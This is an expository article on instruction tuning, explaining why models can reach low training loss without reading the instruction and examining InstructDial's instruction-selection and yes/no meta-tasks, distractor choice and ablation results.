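# Training instruction-following with meta-tasks that test whether a model has understood an instruction

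## Instruction tuning and the shortcut of ignoring the instruction

Instruction tuning trains a language model to do what a written request asks. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and continue training it on many tasks, each stated in ordinary language. A known weakness of the method is that the material accompanying a request often reveals what to do with it, so a model can do well in training while making little use of the request itself. Meta-tasks are extra training exercises meant to prevent this. Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *InstructDial*, proposed two for dialogue models: picking the instruction that fits a given input and output, and answering yes or no to whether an instruction leads to an output. How much such exercises could help depends on how common the weakness is and on what a model knows before instruction tuning begins.

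### How instruction tuning works

Each training example has three parts. The instruction states what to do ("Say whether this film review is positive or negative"). The input is the material to do it on, here the review, and the output is the right answer, "negative". The developer joins instruction and input into a single text, the prompt, and the model learns to continue it with the output. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the examples:

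−log P(output | instruction, input)

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct output given the prompt. This quantity, called the loss, is zero when P is 1 and grows as P falls.

Instruction tuning gives a model practice on varied instructions in the hope that it will also carry out instructions of a new kind. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran an early and influential test of this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took a model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test the model on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed all inference and paraphrase datasets from training.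 The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given solved examples in the prompt. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up all their capacity.

### Zero-shot, few-shot fine-tuning and in-context examples

A zero-shot test gives the model a task with no examples of it, either in training or in the prompt. Researchers use "few-shot" for two procedures. One is few-shot fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small number of examples of the test task and so changes its weights. The other puts solved examples, called in-context examples, in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Wei and colleagues used up to sixteen in-context examples at test time and saw gains on every cluster of tasks.

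The difference affects what a result can show about instructions. During few-shot fine-tuning on one task, every example usually has the same instruction. An instruction that never changes can't help predict which answer goes with which example, so a model can ignore its wording without doing worse in training. When the examples are given in context, two solved ones may make the task obvious, and the instruction is then redundant even for a careful human reader. Zero-shot tests depend most on the instruction, although the input and the list of permitted answers can still be a strong hint.

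### Why the training loss permits the shortcut

Suppose the training data consists of film reviews, always with an instruction to label the review positive or negative, and sentences from weather reports, always with an instruction to translate them into French. A model could learn to label anything that looks like a review and translate anything that looks like a weather report. Its loss would be as low as that of a model that reads every instruction. The two models would behave differently only when the instruction doesn't match the usual type of text. For example, if asked to translate a review into French, the first model would label it positive or negative instead.

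In the training data of this example, the input settles which instruction comes with it. Once the input is known the instruction adds no information, and so

P(output | instruction, input) = P(output | input).

The same point holds approximately when the input nearly settles the instruction. Write H for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing when another is known. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the instruction is H(output | instruction, input), and for a model that ignores it, H(output | input). The second cannot exceed the first by much:

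H(output | input) − H(output | instruction, input) ≤ H(instruction | input).

If the input leaves almost no doubt about the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the model gains almost nothing by reading the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robot models, whose input is a camera image and whose output is a movement, neglect spoken or written commands. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem in the same kind of model to data collection, because one recorded demonstration supplies many images and movements but only one instruction.

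Pairing the same input with different instructions removes the shortcut. Rewording each instruction does not, because the model can still infer the task from the input. FLAN's ten templates per dataset, for example, mostly vary the phrasing. If half the reviews in the example came with the request for French, a model that ignored instructions could do no better than split its probability between the label and the translation, adding one bit of loss on every review.

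Lian and colleagues trained a robot model with the instructions masked out and compared it with the ordinary version on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four sets. In three of the sets, each scene goes with one task, and the model without instructions succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the ordinary model. In the fourth set, several tasks share a scene, so a bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove. The model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time on this set, against 97.4% for the ordinary model.

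That last number is also evidence that a model does not always take an available shortcut. The shortcut was plainly available on three of the four sets, yet the ordinary model, which trained on all four together, used its instructions when it needed them. The formal argument has the same limit, since it shows only that the loss does not rule out the shortcut. Which solution a model ends up with also depends on what it could do before training and on which solution is easier to reach, and those are empirical questions.

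### How much of the instruction earlier models used

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, in five categories. Instructive templates described the inference task ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Moderately misleading templates described a related task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases the other, and extremely misleading ones described an unrelated task, such as judging whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated sentence, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. Null templates added no words. Webson and Pavlick scored every answer as a response to the inference question, so a model that followed a misleading template should have done badly.

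Irrelevant or misleading templates mostly did not hurt the models' accuracy much. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, had no inference tasks in its original training data. After few-shot fine-tuning on 32 examples, it reached a median accuracy of 75.5% with instructive templates, 76.0% with irrelevant ones and 72.6% with extremely misleading ones. GPT-3, given 16 in-context examples and no change to its weights, scored 65.3%, 61.0% and 61.7% in the same order. Webson and Pavlick consider the differences between GPT-3's scores too small to matter in practice.

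The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than it seems, for the reason given above, but the zero-shot results are stronger. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences are grammatical, so if it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. However, T0++ was the only model whose zero-shot accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category. The model with the broadest instruction tuning was therefore the most sensitive to the template's meaning, though its sensitivity was still low.

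Webson and Pavlick rejected the simplest explanation, that models ignore the prompt altogether, because models learned more slowly with misleading and null templates than with instructive ones. This could not happen if the wording had no effect. Their results also don't exactly show the shortcut in the two-dataset example, because T0's training included no inference dataset that it could learn to recognise. The results are better evidence that models follow instructions loosely in general than that they recognise datasets.

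Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on damaged versions of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of over 800 English tasks in which each instruction has a written definition and solved examples. In one version they cut each definition down to the permitted answers. A paragraph asking which sentence makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2.", and most tasks with free-text answers lost their definition completely. Performance on unseen tasks barely changed. In another version they kept the definitions but paired the example inputs with wrong outputs. This also made almost no difference when the model had 50 or fewer training instances per task.

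They then asked where the gains from instruction tuning came from. With one training instance per task, the share of classification answers in a valid format rose from 27% to 97%, and the share of correct answers rose from 12.8% to 43%. Guessing at random among the valid labels gives 42.6%, so the model seems to have learned little beyond the form of an answer at this training size. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, which guessing does not fully explain.

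The prompts in the definition experiment also contained two correct solved examples, so a model with a cut-down definition could often work out the task from those. On its own, the experiment shows that the definition added little beyond the examples and the answer labels, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. This may also help explain why an experiment by Wei and colleagues points the other way. They trained versions of FLAN with no instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, and both did substantially worse on unseen tasks. Kung and Peng agree that removing definitions hurts, but they think it does so because the model loses information about which answers are permitted. That may be right for small models, even when the prompt has no examples. Kung and Peng also trained and tested the 3-billion-parameter T0, whose prompts contain no solved examples,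 on prompts cut down in the same way, and it scored 60.7 overall, against 61.9 with the full prompts. They did not test any model close to FLAN's size.

Kung and Peng repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which scored about three points lower when trained and tested with stripped definitions. But Alpaca, a LLaMA derivative trained on 52,000 varied instructions, lost 9.6 points on free-text tasks and 3.4 on classification when they stripped the definitions only at test time, without any training on this collection. This may be because Alpaca's training data had no clear boundaries between tasks, leaving fewer datasets to recognise, but one comparison cannot establish this.

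Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) studied the same collection in finer detail in *Did You Read the Instructions?*. They marked every sentence of every definition as one of eight kinds of content (such as description of the input, list of labels, meaning of the labels or secondary detail), deleted one kind or group at a time, and retrained. Every prompt also included two solved examples. The scores below are for tasks kept out of training and use Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

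| What the definition contained | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| No secondary detail | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| No description of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| No information about labels | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| No definition at all | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing label information from a definition lowered performance to about the level reached with no definition. Removing other parts hardly affected the smaller model, which did slightly better without a description of the input. The larger model used more of the text. Removing the input description lowered its score on classification tasks by almost six points, which fits poorly with Yin and colleagues' conclusion that such descriptions are unnecessary. In a separate experiment, they deleted phrases from the definitions given to a trained T5-XL for as long as its score did not fall. This removed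 about 60% of the words and raised the score from 50.3 to 53.1.

One result suggests that the models did not ignore the instruction entirely. On tasks whose labels were already familiar from training, deleting the list of labels had no effect, but deleting the explanation of what each label meant lowered scores by 13 points. "Yes" means different things in different tasks, and the models evidently relied on the definition for its meaning in each one.

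### What a model knows before instruction tuning

These findings are from T5, T0, GPT-3 and early LLaMA models, which are several generations old. Kung and Peng also noted that their method could not detect whether a pretrained model already understands instructions to some degree, in which case it would have less to learn from instruction tuning.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found good evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions from answers alone. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about a thousand high-quality answers with the instructions deleted, so that the loss became −log P(output) with nothing to condition on. This forced the model to take the shortcut of ignoring the instruction, since no model could learn from such data which answer belongs to which request. In head-to-head comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned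 version, judged by another language model, the resulting model still won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4% of its comparisons.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that pretraining already links requests to answers, and that tuning mainly makes answer-like text more probable. To check, they measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to an answer to some other instruction. The untuned Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned one for 77.4%. Pretraining data now commonly includes instruction-tuning examples, which could explain the untuned model's result. They therefore repeated the work on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got nearly the same results.

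Fine-tuning on a single narrow task produced a weaker version of the effect. A Llama model trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. Training on chess games did not work, and the model answered almost everything with a chess game. The mathematics model kept to its training format when a request closely resembled its training problems, and otherwise answered more ordinarily. A model can therefore follow instructions in general but fall back on recognizing its dataset when a prompt looks familiar.

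A model can reach a low training loss without reading the instruction and still follow instructions at test time, because the ability may come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, but larger models generally gain more of this ability from pretraining, and the size trend in Yin and colleagues' results is consistent with this. An exercise that teaches a model to connect instructions with outputs should therefore help a strong pretrained model less than it would help the small models of 2022. The remaining danger is that narrow fine-tuning weakens that connection.

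Current systems show signs of that. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on recordings of agents doing household, science and shopping tasks in simulation. Every prompt contained the full task description, but the models' attention to it declined overall during training. Attention is an indirect measure, so Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with one that made the recorded action wrong, such as a request for a red product where the recording showed a click on blue. In most settings, versions of the models from later in training repeated the recorded action more often than earlier ones. They suggest the same shortcut explanation, that a model can lower the loss by predicting recorded actions either from the task or from a familiar sequence.

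*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) is among the recent work that tests small models with instructions that conflict with a familiar task. Larger models can also ignore instructions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed clarifying questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science one and 94.6% in the shopping one. Some of those actions may have been reasonable guesses, because the record of earlier steps stayed visible and could hint at the goal. In household states where the record suggested an obvious next step, the model acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% where the record left the choice open.

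## How the two meta-tasks are built

In both meta-tasks, the answer depends on an instruction in the input, so a model can't work it out from the dialogue alone. Gupta and colleagues built the tasks by rearranging existing training examples, which required no new human labelling. The value of the tasks therefore depends on those examples, and especially on which wrong instructions appear next to the right one.

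### From dialogue datasets to training examples

Gupta and colleagues assembled 48 dialogue tasks from 59 public datasets. In some tasks, the answer is a label, such as the speaker's intent or the emotion in a conversation. In others, the model writes a reply or summary, or repairs a reply that the researchers had corrupted by shuffling, repeating, adding or removing text. Other tasks involve judging, such as choosing the most relevant of four replies.

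The code Gupta and colleagues released converts the datasets in two stages. First, a small program for each dataset sorts the records into common fields, such as the dialogue so far, the final response and any annotations. Each task uses the fields it needs, which gives a file of bare inputs and outputs. A second script then adds an instruction and a closing line that leads into the answer, choosing both at random for each example. The researchers wrote the closing lines and 3 to 10 instructions for each task by hand.

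In one example from the paper, someone at a help desk asks how they can help, and a traveller replies, "I left a suitcase on the train to London the other day." The task is to write the next reply, starting with a given phrase.

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate a response that starts with the provided initial phrase. |
| Extra field | Initial phrase: Please describe |
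| Dialogue | The two turns above |
| Closing line | A response with the provided initial phrase is |
| Output | Please describe the suitcase. |

The output in the table came from the trained model, but in training a reference answer would take its place. The model receives the other rows as one piece of text. Capitalised markers in square brackets show the start of the dialogue, the end of each turn, the end of the dialogue and the start of the closing line. Extra fields have their own labels. If the answer must come from a list, the prompt includes the list, either as plain names or with a number or letter for each option. If the options are numbered or lettered, the model answers with the number or letter.

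The prompts contain no solved examples, because several long dialogues would exceed most models' input limits. A model therefore can't work out the task from examples, as it could in many of the experiments on Super-NaturalInstructions. Gupta and colleagues capped each task at 5,000 training examples because some datasets are much larger than others. They trained BART0 (406 million parameters) and T0 (3 billion), both already instruction-tuned on general language tasks.

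### Turning a finished example into a meta-task item

The first meta-task is instruction selection. The original input and output together become the new input. The original instruction is placed in a lettered list of candidates with wrong instructions, called distractors. A new instruction at the top tells the model to choose the candidate that best fits, and the new output is that candidate's letter.

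In the suitcase example, the new input would contain the dialogue, the phrase "Please describe" and the reply "Please describe the suitcase." The candidates might be (A) name the intent of the response, (B) generate a response that starts with the provided phrase, and (C) summarise the conversation. The correct output is "B".

In the instruction binary task, the model sees only one candidate instruction and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it can lead from the input to the output. For the suitcase item, the answer is "yes" with the original instruction and "no" with the instruction to summarise the conversation. A single finished example can supply one "yes" item and many "no" items.

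Training is otherwise unchanged. The meta-task items go into the same file as the ordinary examples, in the same format, and the model minimises the same loss. The output for a meta-task item is a letter or a "yes" or "no". In effect, each meta-task is another classification task whose input includes an instruction.

The collection already had ordinary tasks that look similar. In one, the model answers yes or no on whether "flight" is the right intent for a request. In another, it answers yes or no on whether a particular relation holds between two speakers. These tasks keep the instruction fixed and vary the label, whereas the instruction binary task varies the instruction.

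The released script has a separate size setting for each meta-task, and the documented setup for test data turns both meta-tasks off. The tests therefore measure ordinary dialogue tasks, and the meta-tasks can only help indirectly. Gupta and colleagues' description of the meta-tasks doesn't give the number of items, the share of "yes" answers or the method of choosing distractors. The missing method is the most serious gap, because the choice of distractors largely determines what a model can learn from the exercise.

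### Why a model has to read the instruction

Suppose each pair of input and output appears equally often with its own instruction and with a distractor. A model that ignores the candidate instruction must give "yes" the same probability, q, in both cases. Its average loss is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q is ½, where it equals ln 2 (about 0.69 nats, or one bit). This is the same penalty as in the earlier example where half the film reviews came with a request for French. A model that compares the candidate with the output can bring its loss close to zero if the labels are correct.

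In instruction selection, a model that ignores the wording of the candidates can only guess a letter. With k candidates in random order, its loss can't fall below ln k, which is 1.10 for three candidates and 1.39 for four. (Four is the number in *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024), a later benchmark that uses the same kind of exercise as a test.)

The balance has to hold within each dataset, not just overall. If 80% of the items from one dataset had the answer "yes", a model could recognise the dataset and reduce its loss there to 0.50 without reading any candidate. Each instruction should also be right about as often as it is wrong, or a model could learn, for example, to reject every request for a summary without looking at the output.

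Even with perfect balance, the argument shows only that the model must read the candidate instruction, not that it compares the instruction with the output. If a dataset serves only one task, the model could still use a version of the original shortcut by learning the wording of the instruction that goes with that dataset and looking for it in the list.

There is still a reason to expect practice at selection to help with ordinary tasks. If every candidate is equally likely to be right before the model sees the output, Bayes' rule gives

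P(instruction j is right | input, output) = P(output | instruction j, input) / Σᵢ P(output | instruction i, input)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The probabilities on the right are the ones that ordinary instruction tuning trains. A model that got better at selection by improving these probabilities would also get better at carrying out instructions. However, the models of Gupta and colleagues answer with a letter, and the loss doesn't require them to reach it this way. They could learn to judge instructions as a separate skill.

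Older work on matching replies to dialogues used two losses of the same form. Feng, Mehri and colleagues (2020), in *None of the Above*, trained small neural networks on chat logs from a technical support forum to score how well each possible reply fitted the dialogue. The binary version learned to accept or reject one reply at a time, and the selection version learned to give the right reply the highest score among ten candidates. Judging is directly tied to scoring here, because either loss can fall only if the scores improve.

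When the right reply was among the ten options, the selection version picked it 56.1% of the time and the binary version 35.7%. Feng and colleagues then added a simple classifier that used all the scores to predict whether the right reply was present. With this classifier, the binary version was more accurate, at 94.1% against 87.8%. It seems that selection mostly taught the networks to rank options, while the binary loss gave them scores more useful for deciding whether any option was good enough. This is some reason to use both meta-tasks, although these networks were tiny by current standards and judged replies, not instructions.

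### When the format of the output gives the answer away

Gupta and colleagues' example of instruction selection is weak because a model can choose the right instruction without reading the dialogue. The dialogue is about buying a house, the last reply is "I like to see what is available", and the output is 8. The candidate instructions are to find the intent, the length of the response, or the value of a slot (a specific detail, such as a city or a time). Only the length is naturally a bare number here. Counting the words would be slightly misleading, since there are seven and the 8 presumably includes the full stop.

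Distractors for the suitcase example range from very easy to impossible. The first three outputs below are the trained model's answers to those instructions.

| Distractor | Output for this dialogue | What rules it out for "Please describe the suitcase." |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intent of the response | lost&found | The output is a sentence, not a label |
| Summarise the conversation | Person2 left a suitcase on the train to London the other day. | The output is a request, not a report |
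| Start with "Please describe" and include the keywords "color" and "any documents" | Please describe the color of the suitcase and any documents in it. | The keywords are missing |
| Write a response that fits the conversation | Any sensible reply | Nothing |

A model can score above chance on the binary task by checking only format if some distractors have the wrong format for the output. Let e be the share of distractors that do. If the labels are balanced and the model answers "no" whenever the format is wrong and "yes" otherwise, it gets every "yes" item right and a share e of the "no" items, so its accuracy is (1 + e)/2.

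In roughly half of the 48 tasks, the answer is a label, a number, or yes or no, so e is near one half if the output is a full reply and the distractors are drawn at random from the whole collection. The model would then score about 75%, and with well-chosen probabilities its loss would be 0.48 instead of 0.69. An output like "lost&found" reveals much more about its task, because hardly any other task produces the name of an intent. If e is 0.9, accuracy is 95% and the loss can fall to 0.17. In instruction selection, the loss can reach zero if every distractor has the wrong format.

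A model that does this still has to read enough of the instruction to tell what kind of answer is wanted. But small models seem to learn that easily from ordinary training. In Kung and Peng's experiments, a single example per task was enough to get almost all classification answers into a valid format. When they forced the 11-billion-parameter T0 to choose from the permitted labels at test time, with no further training, its accuracy on classification tasks rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. A meta-task with easy distractors could therefore raise test scores just by improving the format of the answers, and the gain would be easy to mistake for better understanding.

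The obvious remedy is to take distractors from tasks with the same kind of output. Replies that must start with a phrase, end with a phrase or include certain keywords look alike, so the model has to check the reply against the requirement. Later methods use instructions that differ in only a single detail.

### Distractors that are not wrong

The last row of the table shows a different problem. "Please describe the suitcase." begins with the required phrase, but it is also a good reply to the traveller. If the label only records which task the example came from, the instruction to write a fitting response counts as wrong. The model would then be penalised in the binary task for answering "yes", even though that instruction clearly can lead to that output.

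Instruction selection handles this better because the model only has to find the best candidate, while the binary task gives it no second candidate to compare with. Suppose this exact reply has a 1 in 20 probability under the instruction to start with "Please describe", and a 1 in 1,000 probability under the general one. By the formula above, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the specific instruction, so the recorded label is the sensible choice.

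A reply written for a narrow instruction will usually satisfy a broader one, but few ordinary replies begin with "Please describe". A developer could therefore use narrow instructions as distractors for the outputs of broad ones and avoid the reverse. A program could also check simple requirements, such as an opening phrase or a keyword, and drop any distractor that the output satisfies. Gupta and colleagues don't describe a filter of this kind.

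The main experiment didn't include the task of starting with a phrase in training, so this conflict couldn't have arisen there, but any narrow task can cause the same trouble. Some tasks may even share their wording. In the paper's list of sample prompts, the one for filling in a missing turn is identical to the one for writing an open-ended reply. That may be a copying mistake, but if the training data contained the same overlap, a model couldn't tell from the wording which task was meant.

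This makes it hard to choose good distractors. Instructions from the same family best protect against the format shortcut, but they are also the most likely to share valid outputs.

### Several tasks on the same input

Gupta and colleagues also tried to discourage the shortcut in the ordinary training data by using the same dialogue for several tasks. The paper shows the suitcase dialogue with seven instructions, including to summarise it, find the intent and answer a question about where the traveller was going. This is the remedy from the film-review example. It is more direct than the meta-tasks because the model practises carrying out the instructions as well as judging them.

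The meta-tasks also work better when the dialogue has appeared with all the candidate instructions, because a model then can't find the right one by remembering which instruction goes with which dataset.

The extra fields weaken the remedy, however. A field labelled "initial phrase" almost certainly means the task is to start with a phrase, and a list of intents indicates intent detection. The closing line often restates the task as well. A model could rely on these cues and ignore the instruction, even if every dialogue appeared with many tasks.

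The same cues can leak into a meta-task item. If the suitcase item keeps the label "initial phrase", a model can match it to the words "provided initial phrase" in the right candidate. Without the field, the model couldn't check the instruction, because it wouldn't know which phrase was required. One solution would be to write the phrase into the instruction, so the candidates become "start with 'Please describe'", "start with 'Could you'" and so on. The model would then have to compare each candidate with the reply.

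### "None of the above"

The other companion measure applies to classification tasks. The right answer is usually among the options, so a model can pick the least bad one without deciding whether it is correct. Gupta and colleagues therefore added "none of the above" to some training examples. In half of these it replaces the right answer and so becomes correct, and in the other half it replaces a randomly chosen option. The paper says 5% of examples were changed this way, while the sample command in the released code uses 10%.

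The option would suit instruction selection particularly well, although Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they used it there. If the right instruction were missing from the list but one distractor had a matching format, a model that relies on format would choose the distractor, and the loss would penalise that choice.

They took the idea from Feng and colleagues, whose results were not very encouraging. Training the selection version with the extra option raised its accuracy at detecting a missing answer only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and lowered its accuracy at finding the right reply from 56.1% to 55.4%. Adding the separate classifier to the version trained without the option gave 87.8% accuracy at detecting a missing answer, with almost no loss in finding the right one, so Feng and colleagues recommended the classifier instead. They suggested that the option had replaced strong distractors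 and correct replies that the network needed to learn from.

That drawback should be smaller for Gupta and colleagues, who added "none of the above" to a few percent of examples, while Feng and colleagues included it in every set. The benefit may also be smaller. In Gupta and colleagues' ablation, leaving out the option lowered scores on unseen classification tasks much less than leaving out the meta-tasks did.

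## Results on unseen tasks and in few-shot settings

The evidence that these two meta-tasks help comes mainly from a single ablation. Gupta and colleagues trained the 406-million-parameter DIAL-BART0 with and without the meta-tasks and tested both versions on six tasks left out of training. The version trained with meta-tasks was much better at choosing a reply from a list and slightly better on three other tasks, but the replies it generated scored slightly worse for coherence and similarity to reference replies. They concluded that the meta-tasks improve a model's understanding of instructions. A narrower explanation, that the meta-tasks gave the model practice at choosing from a list of long options, fits the results at least as well. They did not compare training with and without the meta-tasks in few-shot settings.

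### What the ablation found

In two of the six unseen tasks, the model chooses among written-out options. In response selection, it picks the most relevant of four replies to a dialogue, and in answer selection, it picks the answer to a question about a conversation. In relation classification, it names the relation between two people, such as siblings. In fact checking, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a reply, refutes it or does neither. In the last two tasks, the model writes a reply, which must begin with a given phrase in one task and use some background knowledge in the other.

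| Unseen task and measure | With meta-tasks | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response selection, accuracy | 66.7 | 44.5 | −22.2 |
| Answer selection, accuracy | 59.5 | 52.0 | −7.5 |
| Relation classification, accuracy | 17.8 | 14.1 | −3.7 |
| Fact checking, accuracy | 35.6 | 35.4 | −0.2 |
| Begins with a phrase, accuracy | 56.3 | 52.5 | −3.8 |
| Begins with a phrase, BLEU-2 | 13.1 | 14.1 | +1.0 |
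| Begins with a phrase, Rouge-L | 26.4 | 28.1 | +1.7 |
| Begins with a phrase, GRADE | 60.2 | 61.3 | +1.1 |
| Uses background knowledge, F1 | 27.8 | 29.6 | +1.8 |
| Uses background knowledge, BLEU-2 | 11.1 | 11.8 | +0.7 |
| Uses background knowledge, Rouge-L | 21.4 | 22.1 | +0.7 |
| Uses background knowledge, GRADE | 68.5 | 70.5 | +2.0 |

Accuracy on the "begins with" task is the share of replies that start with the required phrase. BLEU-2, Rouge-L and F1 measure how much a reply's wording overlaps with that of a reference reply. GRADE automatically scores how coherent a reply is with the dialogue.

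Without the meta-tasks, the model's scores on the four classification tasks fell by a total of 33.6 points. Response selection accounts for 22.2 of those points, about two thirds. Guessing among four replies would give 25%, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing on that task. Fact checking has three possible answers, so guessing would give 33.3%. The model didn't do much better than that with or without the meta-tasks, so this task can't show whether they help.

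The choice of test examples can't explain the response selection result. Gupta and colleagues tested response selection on 1,000 examples, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2 points. The changes in answer selection and relation classification are also larger than sampling error of that size would usually produce. The 3.8-point change in "begins with" accuracy is less than two standard errors, if the two test results are treated as independent.

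Scores also vary from one training run to another. The results for the full model are averages over three runs, each with a new sample of training data, but Gupta and colleagues don't give the spread between runs or the number of runs behind each ablation. An early draft of their paper reported two versions of the model trained without instructions, with "begins with" scores of 50.0 and 59.3, and explained only one of them. The two may have differed in set-up as well as by chance, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a change of three or four points.

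### Practice at choosing from long options

Instruction selection is a multiple-choice task in which every option is a sentence, and response selection has the same form with replies as the options. Gupta and colleagues give response ranking as an example of a task where the options are too long to repeat, so the model should answer with a number or letter. To succeed at this test, a model therefore needs at least two skills that have little to do with following varied instructions: comparing several long texts and naming one by its index.

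Apart from instruction selection, none of the training tasks gave the model direct practice at comparing separate, sentence-length options and picking one. Gupta and colleagues list about three dozen other training tasks for the main experiment. Several require a choice among short labels, such as emotions, intents or persuasion strategies, and several require a yes or no, such as whether two speakers reached a deal. Gupta and colleagues removed tasks in which the model chooses among candidate replies or answers, to keep the test fair. The most similar remaining tasks are ones such as finding an incoherent turn, where the answer is a position in the dialogue.

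The table below shows the model before dialogue training, then the full version, then the other ablations, each with one component left out. The last row replaces the instructions and closing lines with the name of the task, but keeps the options and labelled fields.

| Version | Response selection | Answer selection | Relation classification | Fact checking | Begins with, accuracy | Knowledge, F1 |
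|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, before dialogue training | 22.2 | 58.5 | 6.3 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| DIAL-BART0, full version | 66.7 | 59.5 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 56.3 | 27.8 |
| No meta-tasks | 44.5 | 52.0 | 14.1 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 29.6 |
| No "none of the above" | 66.5 | 57.2 | 17.2 | 35.9 | 56.1 | 28.0 |
| No earlier tuning on general tasks | 40.1 | 52.7 | 17.1 | 35.1 | 53.9 | 29.8 |
| No instructions | 23.0 | 43.2 | 15.1 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 30.1 |

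On answer selection, BART0 scored 58.5 before any dialogue training. Training on the dialogue tasks without the meta-tasks lowered this to 52.0, while training with them raised it to 59.5. Gupta and colleagues point out that BART0 had practised multiple-choice question answering in its earlier training. It seems likely that the dialogue tasks weakened this ability somewhat and that the meta-tasks helped preserve it. If so, the meta-tasks added little to the model's understanding of answer selection.

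The version with no earlier tuning on general tasks started from BART-large, the model from which BART0 was made. It lost 26.6 points on response selection and 6.8 on answer selection, but less than one point on relation classification and fact checking. Removing the meta-tasks produced almost the same losses on the two selection tasks. General instruction tuning and the meta-tasks have fairly little in common, but both include practice at multiple choice, which may explain the similar losses. Response selection may also just be easy to disrupt, since its scores fell sharply in three of the four ablations.

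Some of the 22 points may come from answers in the wrong form. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues took the model's most probable next word at each step and describe no rule restricting it to the listed options. A model that wrote out the best reply in full instead of giving its index could be marked wrong. Allowing only valid labels, as Kung and Peng did with T0, would be a simple check. If the version without meta-tasks scored close to 66.7 under that restriction, it would have been able to judge the replies all along.

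Practice with options doesn't explain every drop in accuracy from removing the meta-tasks. Accuracy also fell on relation classification, which uses short labels that both versions had practised, and on writing a reply that begins with a given phrase, which involves no options. These drops are small and come from an unknown number of runs, so they are weak evidence that the meta-tasks improve understanding.

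The two explanations also overlap. To choose the right instruction, a model has to judge whether two pieces of text belong together, and response selection depends on a similar judgement about a dialogue and a reply. The meta-tasks could therefore have taught the model to make this kind of judgement, which is more than learning to answer with a letter but has little to do with carrying out instructions.

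### How much these tests depend on the instruction

If the meta-tasks improve understanding of instructions, they should help most on tasks where the instruction matters most. The scores of the version without instructions show roughly which tasks those are. That version fell to the level of guessing on response selection and lost 16.3 points on answer selection, but only 2.7 on relation classification and 0.2 on fact checking. When the task was to begin a reply with a given phrase, it still did so half the time, presumably because the task's name and a field labelled "initial phrase" made the task clear enough. On the remaining task, its F1 score was higher than the full model's.

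So the instruction mattered most in the same two tasks where the meta-tasks helped most. This fits the conclusion of Gupta and colleagues, but it also fits the other explanation, since these are the two tasks with long options. The version without instructions probably had no meta-tasks either, because there would have been no instructions to choose between. If that is right, it is fairer to compare it with the version that had instructions but no meta-tasks, which scored 44.5 on response selection, against 23.0 without instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning had therefore already taught the model to make considerable use of the instruction.

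Gupta and colleagues also broke down the full model's scores by the wording of the instruction.

| Unseen task | Lowest score for any wording | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Response selection | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Answer selection | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Relation classification | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Fact checking | 34.7 | 37.1 |
| Begins with a phrase, accuracy | 49.8 | 62.3 |
| Uses background knowledge, F1 | 26.6 | 28.6 |

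On answer selection, changing the wording of the instruction could move the full model's accuracy by 22.5 points, three times the effect of the meta-tasks on that task. With the worst wording, the full model scored about the same as the average for the version without meta-tasks. A model that understands instructions well shouldn't depend so much on phrasing, and Gupta and colleagues list this sensitivity among the limitations of their work. They don't report scores for each wording for the version without meta-tasks, which might have been even more sensitive.

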